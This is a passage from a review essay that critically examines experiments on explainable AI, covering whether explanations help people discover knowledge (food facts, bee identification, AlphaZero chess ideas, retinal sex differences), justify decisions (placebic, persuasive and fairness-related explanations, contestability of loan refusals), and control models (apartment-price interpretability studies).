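In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) adapted the Alien Zoo so that players set limits on each plant and a program searched within those limits for a healthy diet. They compared two programs, UFCE and DiCE, with a no-explanation group, and analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants. Players with either program earned more points and were better at identifying the relevant plants than players with no explanations. UFCE players earned more points than DiCE players but were not significantly better at identifying the plants.

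The points are weak evidence of learning, because the game fed the program's suggestion to the alien. The answers about the plants are better evidence, although the instructions may have discouraged people from looking for a general rule. Players read that the aliens on each planet had their own diet, but the game used one model for all of them.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show what user feedback contributes, because both programs used the player's limits and no group saw counterfactuals without setting limits. The study also has mixed aims. Suffian and colleagues wanted people to discover relationships in unfamiliar data, but they also counted satisfaction, trust and greater reliance on the suggestions as successes. Greater reliance can conflict with discovery, because people who always rely on the suggestions don't need to discover anything themselves.

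Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, isolated the effect of control more carefully. They gave 64 students half an hour to work out which of five features, labelled A to E, determined an outcome F. Everyone could request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. The program added a penalty of 100 for failing to change the outcome to this weighted distance:

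Σ wᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / rangeᵢ

The sum runs over the features, and dividing each change by the feature's range makes the changes comparable. With a larger weight wᵢ, a change to feature i adds more to the sum, so the program changes that feature less often. The weights stayed equal for one group, the program varied them at random for another, and the third group set them with sliders and could exclude features.

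Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed weights, but reported more frustration and mental effort. All the students then took a test in which they identified the features that mattered, predicted outcomes for new cases, and chose changes that would reverse those outcomes. The three groups averaged 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 out of 10, with no significant difference, so students did not measurably learn more from the extra exploration. Students with fixed weights rated their own understanding of the algorithm highest, at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 for those with sliders.

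Kölmel and colleagues' study is much closer to a pure test of discovery than Suffian and colleagues' game, because the task was to find relationships in data and the questions covered new cases. It had no group without explanations, but the counterfactuals probably taught people something, because the model gave the same outcome for all ten original cases. The students could hardly have worked out from those cases alone what would change the outcome.

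These counterfactuals could not reveal how features D and E depended on each other, because neither feature affected F. A student who wanted to know this would have had to look at the data directly.

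## Can explanations teach people about the real world?

Players of the alien game could learn only about invented plants. Other experiments have used food, wild bees, chess and photographs of the eye, so participants could learn things that are true outside the experiment. In some of these experiments the knowledge was new only to the participants, but in the chess and eye studies it was also new to leading specialists.

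### Facts about food

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, studied incidental learning, or what people learn while doing something else. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient. Each question depended on one of eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each fact: one to measure what they already knew, one with some kind of help, and a later one without help to test whether they had learned the fact.

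The help came from a pretend AI called the Meal Assistant, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Each participant also answered some questions without it. On some of these they learned only whether they had been right, and on others they also read an explanation after answering. The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

(final score − first score) / (1 − first score)

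Someone who goes from 50% to 67% correct has made about a third of the possible improvement and scores roughly 0.33. If the final score is lower than the first, the fall is divided by the first score instead.

The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different kind of AI help:

| AI help | People | Gain while help was visible | Learning from AI help | Learning from an explanation after answering | Learning from "right" or "wrong" only |
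|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.325 | 0.189 |
| The same, but after the person's own first choice | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.354 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices while the help was on the screen, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than being told whether they were right. The researchers repeated that experiment with 270 new participants (elsewhere the paper gives 300), and every significant difference held.

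Gajos and Mamykina think the recommendation let people skip the reasoning. Someone who sees which meal to choose can click on it without reading further, but someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion. The idea came partly from research on navigation aids. People who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without turn arrows, but learned more without them.

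No single experiment compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation, so this conclusion relies on comparing different groups of people. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, and most in the third were paid crowdworkers. The replication used only volunteers and got the same result, which makes recruitment an unlikely cause. Screen design is harder to rule out, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the recommended answer in the other two experiments. People may therefore have noticed the explanation more when it appeared alone.

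The benefit was also uneven. With the explanation alone, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored 0.388, while the rest scored 0.255. Half the participants in the first experiment finished within six minutes, so nobody knows whether such learning lasts.

### Why did people learn about food but not bees?

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people to identify three similar species of wild bee. Everyone classified ten photographs alone, ten with help from a real model, and then ten alone again. One of the six groups saw only the model's prediction, and another saw the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The other four saw an explanation as well as the prediction. The explanation was either image patches marked as relevant or irrelevant, or three similar photographs that the model had classified the same way.

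Accuracy rose in all six groups while participants had help, then fell back to about where it had started. The groups that saw explanations did no better than the groups that saw only predictions, either with the help or after it ended.

The bee and food studies agree where their designs overlap. Every group in the bee study saw the model's prediction, as people did in the first two food experiments, which also found no measurable benefit for learning. Chiaburu and colleagues had no group that saw explanations without predictions, the condition in which explanations helped people learn in the food study.

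The bee explanations were also harder to learn from. A sentence about avocados gives people the fact they need for the next avocado question, but when they see a highlighted patch on a bee's back, they have to work out whether its colour, hair or shine matters. Unlike the Meal Assistant, which was always right, the bee model made mistakes, and an explanation of a wrong prediction could teach people the wrong thing. When the model was wrong, people who saw similar photographs agreed with it 63% or 69% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 47% and 52% for people who saw only predictions, and 45% and 48% for people who saw highlighted patches.

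The bee study had no group that worked without AI from start to finish, so tiredness could have hidden some learning in the last ten photographs. But tiredness should have affected all the groups similarly, so it doesn't explain why showing explanations with predictions was no better than showing predictions alone.

### Can people learn with the answer in front of them?

Changing the explanation, rather than removing the recommendation, may also help people learn. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They made five choices without AI before the main task and five more after it. The AI was right about 71% of the time, compared with about 30% for unaided people in earlier tests.

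One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable. A contrastive explanation adds that many people would choose resistance training, and focuses on how the two differ. Resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A second model, fitted to choices lay people had made without help, predicted that choosing resistance training was the likely mistake.

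People who saw contrastive explanations improved significantly more on the unaided choices than people who saw one-sided ones. The content of an explanation can therefore affect learning even when the recommendation is visible. The evidence that predicting the person's mistake helped is weaker, because people who saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise learned only slightly less, and the difference was marginally significant.

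The food explanations were also contrastive, in that they covered only the differences between the two meals, but people still learned little from them when they came with a recommendation. People may learn more when an explanation points out the mistake they were about to make, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

More recent experiments with AI assistants suggest something similar, although most of them tested help with a task rather than explanations of a model. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people practised arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had AI help and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. The harm was greatest among those who had used the AI to get direct answers. This is a worse outcome than in the bee study, where people only returned to their starting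 level.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations between AI assistants and people solving games, in two studies with 139 and 111 participants. People tended to do better later, without the assistant, if it had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had given them the next move. These are correlations, and people who were already struggling may have asked for moves more often. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who requested help with logic puzzles did worse once help was no longer available.

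*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) calls a task "copyable" if a person can answer it correctly just by repeating a correct verdict. Feeding the aliens was copyable. Choosing a meal is also copyable when the AI names the meal, but not when it only mentions the avocado.

Feedback on outcomes may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to see when people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They tended to outperform it when people received both explanations and outcome feedback, and to fall short when people received explanations without feedback. The reanalysis measured performance with the AI still present, so it is only indirect evidence about learning. People in the food study learned from explanations without feedback, but their AI never made a mistake. With a less reliable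 AI, they would need a way to tell which explanations to believe.

### Chess ideas that were new to grandmasters

In all these experiments, somebody already knew what the participants were meant to learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four current or former world chess champions something that no person knew. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself and was stronger than any human.

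AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction in these numbers. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected, and looked for a list of weights, *v*, mostly zeros, that satisfied

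*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at each step. The product *v* · *z* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, so it measures how strongly the idea is present. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers filtered the candidate ideas in two stages. They first took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating an idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates as useless for teaching. They then kept an idea only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the idea's weights better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

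Each grandmaster studied three or four of the surviving ideas. The players first solved four puzzles per idea, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Nobody described the ideas in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
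| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this mix of results. The gain would still be statistically significant if the thirteen results were independent, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

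In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. A grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

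The study compared each player's score only with that player's earlier score. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so the second test should not have been systematically easier. But the players may have learned something more general, such as to distrust natural-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for unusual ideas.

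The researchers could have tested the grandmasters with a better comparison, which they had used on the early version of AlphaZero. That version learned much faster from positions that illustrated one idea than from positions chosen at random from AlphaZero's games. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the experiment can't show whether the selection helped people too. If the grandmasters would have improved just as much by studying any of AlphaZero's solutions, the method for finding ideas contributed nothing to their learning.

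Still, of these studies, this one comes closest to the most ambitious form of explaining to discover, where the knowledge is new to everyone. It is also close to an application-grounded test, since strong players regularly train on puzzles.

### What doctors had not seen in the eye

Eye doctors can't normally tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but machine-learning models can. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) used explanations of such a model to find out what doctors were missing. Predicting sex from the retina has little medical use, but it makes a good test case because hospitals record patients' sex, so researchers can check the answers.

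The study had four stages:

1. **Build a model.** The researchers trained a model on about 3,300 photographs. When they showed it one male and one female eye from new photographs, it would rank them correctly about 66% of the time in one collection and 73% in another. Guessing would give 50%.
2. **Look for ideas.** Saliency maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers also altered photographs to make the model more confident that they were male or female. The "male" versions gained vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. From these images the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses that they could measure.
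3. **Explore.** They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine showed significant differences.
4. **Verify.** They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up.

The verified hypotheses were that male eyes have a greater total vessel length, more branches, more branching points, greater vessel coverage in the upper outer retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc. The first three come from the same map of the vessels, so they are not independent discoveries.

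The differences were small. The number of branches differed between the sexes by 1.07 standard deviations in the exploration stage, but by only 0.27 in the verification stage. Differences often shrink like this when researchers select the most promising results from a small sample, which is why they test those results again. Two of the five results were barely significant, with adjusted *p*-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The 400 photographs also came from fewer than 400 people, so some showed two eyes of the same person, and a test that treats these as coming from separate people will overstate the certainty of the results.

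Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs and chose the male eye in each. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and judged 100 pairs again without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the novices' from 52.0% to 66.2%, which is about as accurate as the model was on the harder of its two collections.

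These gains are large, but nobody took the second test without training or practised without hearing about the features. Practising on fifty pairs with feedback might have taught people something by itself. Delavari and colleagues mention an older study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill that usually takes long experience. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, novices quickly performed as well as professionals. This makes it plausible that the descriptions helped here too, and would explain why the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage.

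The discovery may not have been entirely new. Before this study, a team led by Yamashita had measured about 40 features of retinal photographs and reported sex differences in the vessels, the optic disc and the area around it. Delavari and colleagues object that this team didn't correct for testing so many features, which makes false positives likely. That criticism is fair, but the team had still reported differences in the same parts of the eye by starting from clinical measurements. The new study had no comparison group of researchers writing hypotheses without the model's explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations added.

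The five features also leave much unexplained. Given one male and one female eye, a model trained on about 1.8 million photographs can tell which is which 97% of the time, far better than the trained ophthalmologists. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive.

### From the model to the world

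These experiments used different standards for a right answer. In the food and retina studies, the right answer was a fact about a meal or a patient. In the exercise study, it came from a formula fitted to one expert's choices, and in the chess study, it was AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who learns to imitate AlphaZero probably gets better at chess, because AlphaZero wins, but someone who learns to imitate a model of disease may pick up only the model's mistakes.

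The philosophers Zednik and Boelsen (2020) discuss this problem in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as "link uncertainty", Emily Sullivan's term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent. Sullivan's example is Deep Patient, a model that predicts diseases from medical records. Its predictions are reliable, but it might be using the fact that doctors test some kinds of patient more often than others.

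Explanations can reduce this uncertainty by showing which pattern the model has learned. If a feature attribution shows that Deep Patient predicts diabetes mainly from weight and family history, a doctor will recognise these as causes of the disease. If the feature with the largest score is unexpected, it may be an irrelevant correlation or a cause that nobody knew about, and the doctor can't determine which from the attribution.

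Zednik and Boelsen think counterfactual explanations can go further, because people normally identify causes by asking whether changing one thing, with everything else the same, would change the result. This reasoning is safe when the question is about the model itself, such as what would raise a credit score. They accept that it is insecure in science, because the model can be wrong about the world. For example, a counterfactual from the pneumonia model would suggest that asthma lowers a patient's risk, because the model can't hold constant the extra care that asthma patients received.

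Zednik and Boelsen therefore treat explanations as a source of hypotheses. They imagine counterfactuals from Deep Patient in which the risk of diabetes falls when a patient loses weight and also has no sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Researchers might then suspect that excess weight causes diabetes mainly in people with sleep apnoea, and design experiments to test this. That example is invented, but the retina study did test hypotheses inspired by its explanations. Nine of the 14 failed one of the two tests. The sharper optic disc was one of the most consistent patterns in the altered images, but it showed no significant difference in real photographs.

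Knowledge of the subject helps researchers decide which hypotheses are worth testing. Roscher and colleagues call for scientific consistency, meaning that results should be plausible and agree with established principles. Researchers can build those principles into a model, for instance by penalising predictions that break a law of physics, or check the results against them afterwards. Both approaches work well when the principles are well supported, but a strict check could lead researchers to reject a real discovery because it contradicts what experts believe. Roscher and colleagues accept that results can be valuable without such a check.

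Expert judgement can also make a false idea look reasonable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) gives an example from the history of breast cancer treatment. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because their theory of the disease implied that this would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Roscher and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who were asked to explain why something might be true became more confident that it was, even when it was false. A scientist who has just thought of a reason for a pattern in a saliency map is therefore a poor judge of whether the pattern is real.

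The further evidence a finding needs depends on the claim. To show that vessels branch more in male eyes, researchers need to test new photographs and check that nothing else differs between the men and women. The 2023 retina study compared men and women of similar age, but had no information on ethnicity. In a later study of eyes damaged by diabetes, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the same research group matched male and female patients for age, ethnicity and severity of disease.

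Researchers should also test a pattern in other places. The photographs used to verify the five features came from the same hospital department as some of the model's training photographs, so the features might partly reflect that hospital's cameras or patients. Models can lose accuracy when they are used somewhere new. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), a model predicted sex correctly about 87% of the time on photographs from the collection used to build it, but 79% of the time on photographs from an eye clinic.

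Testing a causal claim usually requires an intervention. New records could confirm that people with both excess weight and sleep apnoea often develop diabetes, but a randomised trial would be needed to show whether treating the apnoea protects them.

It is safer to test hypotheses before teaching them, as Delavari and colleagues did before training the ophthalmologists. Without those tests, they would have taught all 14 differences between male and female eyes suggested by the model's explanations, including nine that the tests failed to confirm.

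## What do experiments on explanations as justification show?

Someone who reads why a bank refused their loan might accept the refusal, judge whether it was fair, or try to get a different decision. Researchers have studied all three as results of justification, and each requires a different experiment.

| Outcome | What the experiment needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| People accept the decision | A no-explanation group, and ideally a group with an empty explanation | More people agree with the decision or follow it |
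| People judge its fairness correctly | Fair and unfair decisions, and a standard for telling them apart | People rate the fair decisions higher |
| People contest or change it | Right and wrong decisions and someone who can reverse them, or a chance to reapply | Reviewers reverse only the wrong decisions, or applicants who follow the advice get approved |

Acceptance is the easiest to measure, but on its own it can't distinguish a good justification from mere persuasion.

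### Explanations without information

In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when she gave no reason and 94% when she said she was in a rush. When she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a mock diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as the claim that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real explanations of how the app supposedly used her details and how certain it was.

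| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebic explanations did almost as well as the real ones, but they combined an empty reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", with a promise that the salad would give the best result. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The no-explanation group apparently saw no such promise, so the promise may have influenced people more than the empty reason did. The groups were also very small. If the explanations made no difference, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Eiband and colleagues suggest larger studies, with a placebic group for comparison.

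Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested explanations of an image classifier. When the explanations made little sense, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it.

### Explanations written to persuade

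A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so researchers can easily vary how persuasive an explanation is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

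The researchers expected people to follow the predictions more often as the explanations became more persuasive, but only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people did so compared with showing the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and participants may have found them unconvincing. None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which may explain why.

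Participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, so they could notice when a confident argument had misled them. A loan applicant who reads one explanation of one refusal gets no such feedback, so persuasion might work better on applicants than it did in this experiment.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made the answers harder to check. They gave 125 high school graduates problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace.

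| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues' results don't support the sharp contrast they draw between two-sided arguments and other explanations. They conclude that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while one-sided arguments and reasoning traces make people accept both. But one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 3.8, and people with the full trace separated right from wrong answers as well as people with two-sided arguments did. Two-sided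 arguments did reduce acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about seven points, though each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The participants' ratings are more troubling. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model wrote these arguments after the first model answered, so they weren't an account of how the first model reached its answer. People can find a justification helpful even if it has nothing to do with how the system made its decision.

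### Telling fair decisions from unfair ones

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations help people notice racial bias. They asked 160 crowdworkers to judge predictions about whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. Half saw predictions from a model trained on the original records, which were known to be racially biased. The other half saw predictions from a model trained on records the researchers had adjusted to reduce the bias against African American defendants.

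Each person rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the six were about defendants for whom the original model's prediction would have been different if only their race had been different. Participants saw one of four types of explanation:

- the weight the model gave to each feature
- the share of people with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome
- a counterfactual explanation of the defendant's prediction
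- the outcomes of similar past defendants

On average, people rated the adjusted model as fairer and the two race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others. Explanations of the individual case tended to widen the gap between those two predictions and the rest. Counterfactuals exposed this gap significantly better than feature weights did, probably because participants could read in them that a different race would have changed the prediction. Participants who saw only the weights had to work out whether race was decisive for the defendant.

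But a third of the participants thought it was fair to use race to predict crime, or were neutral about it. These participants didn't rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. A counterfactual can show people that race changed a prediction, but not whether that was wrong. If researchers score fairness judgements against a standard their participants reject, they are partly measuring moral disagreement.

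The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of them helps. The race-dependent cases were all close calls, with the original model only about 52% confident on average. Some participants may have objected to how uncertain the prediction was rather than to the role of race, especially if they saw that similar defendants often had the opposite outcome.

Dodge and colleagues showed every participant an explanation, but people making real decisions may choose not to look at one. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a real $10,000 loan. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk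 scores and only about 45% the explanations.

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to skip the explanations than those whose pay didn't. The gap was about 10 percentage points in a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness. It almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, which suggests that participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading. An explanation that exposes bias in a laboratory may therefore do little in a bank where staff have a financial incentive to ignore it.

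### Grounds for an appeal

Someone who has been refused a loan has more reason to read the explanation. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about hypothetical AI decisions, including credit scoring. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another replied that an explanation might also show someone they had no reason to appeal. A third was willing to give up explanations for a more accurate system, as long as she could still appeal and discuss her score with someone.

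These comments show what people hope to do with explanations, but not whether explanations help them win appeals. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, where they varied explanations and the right to appeal separately. They asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan it had refused. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received, and a right to appeal improved ratings of the procedure. The researchers had expected the right to appeal to have a larger effect when Kim also had an explanation, since an appeal needs grounds, but they found no evidence of this.

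Participants also doubted that an appeal would give Kim much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 on average without an appeal, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. Nobody in the study appealed, and participants had no way to know whether the refusal was correct. The results show what makes a process look fair, and a bank could improve these ratings without reversing any wrong decisions.

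Standard explanations may also not give people good grounds for contesting a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which people accept that the decision was right and change their circumstances to get a better one. Counterfactuals suit recourse. Wachter and colleagues hoped they would also help people contest decisions, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals rarely show that a particular decision was wrong.

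Suppose a rejected applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone identical who earned £100 more. She may reasonably object that two such similar people should get the same answer. But the mistake, if there is one, could be the approval of the other person. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger grounds for reversing a decision:

- Other models with equally good support would have decided differently.
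- The lender used incorrect information about the applicant, and the correct information would change the decision.
- The lender overlooked other evidence about the applicant that would change the decision.

An explanation can still help someone find such grounds. An applicant who learns that her income was decisive knows to check the figure the lender used. If she can't see that figure, she has what *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes as an explanation without evidence. She may also want to dispute the lender's policy. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that this kind of challenge requires the rationale behind a decision as well as information about the system.

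Some of this is required by law. Under Regulation B in the United States, a lender's reasons for a refusal "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

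People may need help to use such rights. In Yurrita, Verma and colleagues' *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), people affected by automated decisions asked for help understanding and contesting those decisions. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* describes the design of tools for social counsellors, who help clients challenge administrative decisions. The counsellors cared most about information on the procedure and being able to explore the model's predictions.

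A direct test of whether explanations help people contest decisions would have to follow appeals through to the final decision. Researchers could plant errors in some applicants' records, give half the applicants explanations, and send any appeals to reviewers who don't know where the errors are. They would need to count both the wrong refusals that reviewers reverse and the correct refusals that reviewers reverse by mistake. If explanations merely made everyone more willing to appeal, reviewers might correct more errors but also grant more unfounded appeals.

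### Should explanations raise trust?

Many researchers treat greater trust as a benefit of explanation. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues point out that people may reject a fair process because it looks unfair. Palod and colleagues describe the field's original problem as getting people to trust systems that were reliable but opaque. If people underestimate a system, as Nourani and colleagues' participants did, more trust would make their judgment of it more accurate.

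The reply is that trust should match the system's reliability. Palod and colleagues define appropriate trust as trusting correct answers and distrusting incorrect ones. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues similarly call for "appropriate fairness perceptions", which are high only when the system is fair. By this standard, a placebic explanation is a poor way to correct undeserved distrust, because it would increase trust in a bad system just as much. Eiband and colleagues warn that companies could use placebic explanations to deceive people, but also suggest using them as placeholders until an app has collected enough information for real ones. That seems unwise, since it would encourage trust when the app has the least information about its user.

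The reply is right about the goal, but "appropriate trust" can mean either that people's overall trust matches how often a system is right or that they can tell which of its decisions are right. The first doesn't guarantee the second. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the system's confidence brought people's trust closer to its reliability without making their decisions more accurate.

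For someone contesting a decision, knowing whether the model was wrong in their case matters more than knowing how much to trust it overall. Several people in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops accepted that a system might be right 95% of the time, but worried about being among the other 5%. A loan applicant may trust the lender's model as much as its accuracy warrants and still not know whether it was wrong about her.

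## Do explanations help people control and improve AI systems?

In several large experiments on control, explanations did not help people catch a model's mistakes, and in some they made people miss more. The evidence on improvement is more encouraging, but the best-known experiments can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of letting people edit the model.

### Overlooking the flaw in a clear model

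Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but the researchers varied how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or a black box. The two-feature formula was:

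predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw the model's short formula were the best at guessing its prediction before seeing it (forward simulation). But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed an invented apartment with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. Anyone reading the formula could have noticed that this was a lot to pay for extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. Yet in three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box.

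| Experiment | Participants | Change to the design | How much less people corrected a clear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, warning | 403 | The same, plus a message that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 (not significant) |

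The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics. The harm was small to moderate where it appeared. The invented apartment had no true price, but the researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula made larger errors on the real apartment than people who saw a black box, and people with no model did better than people with one.

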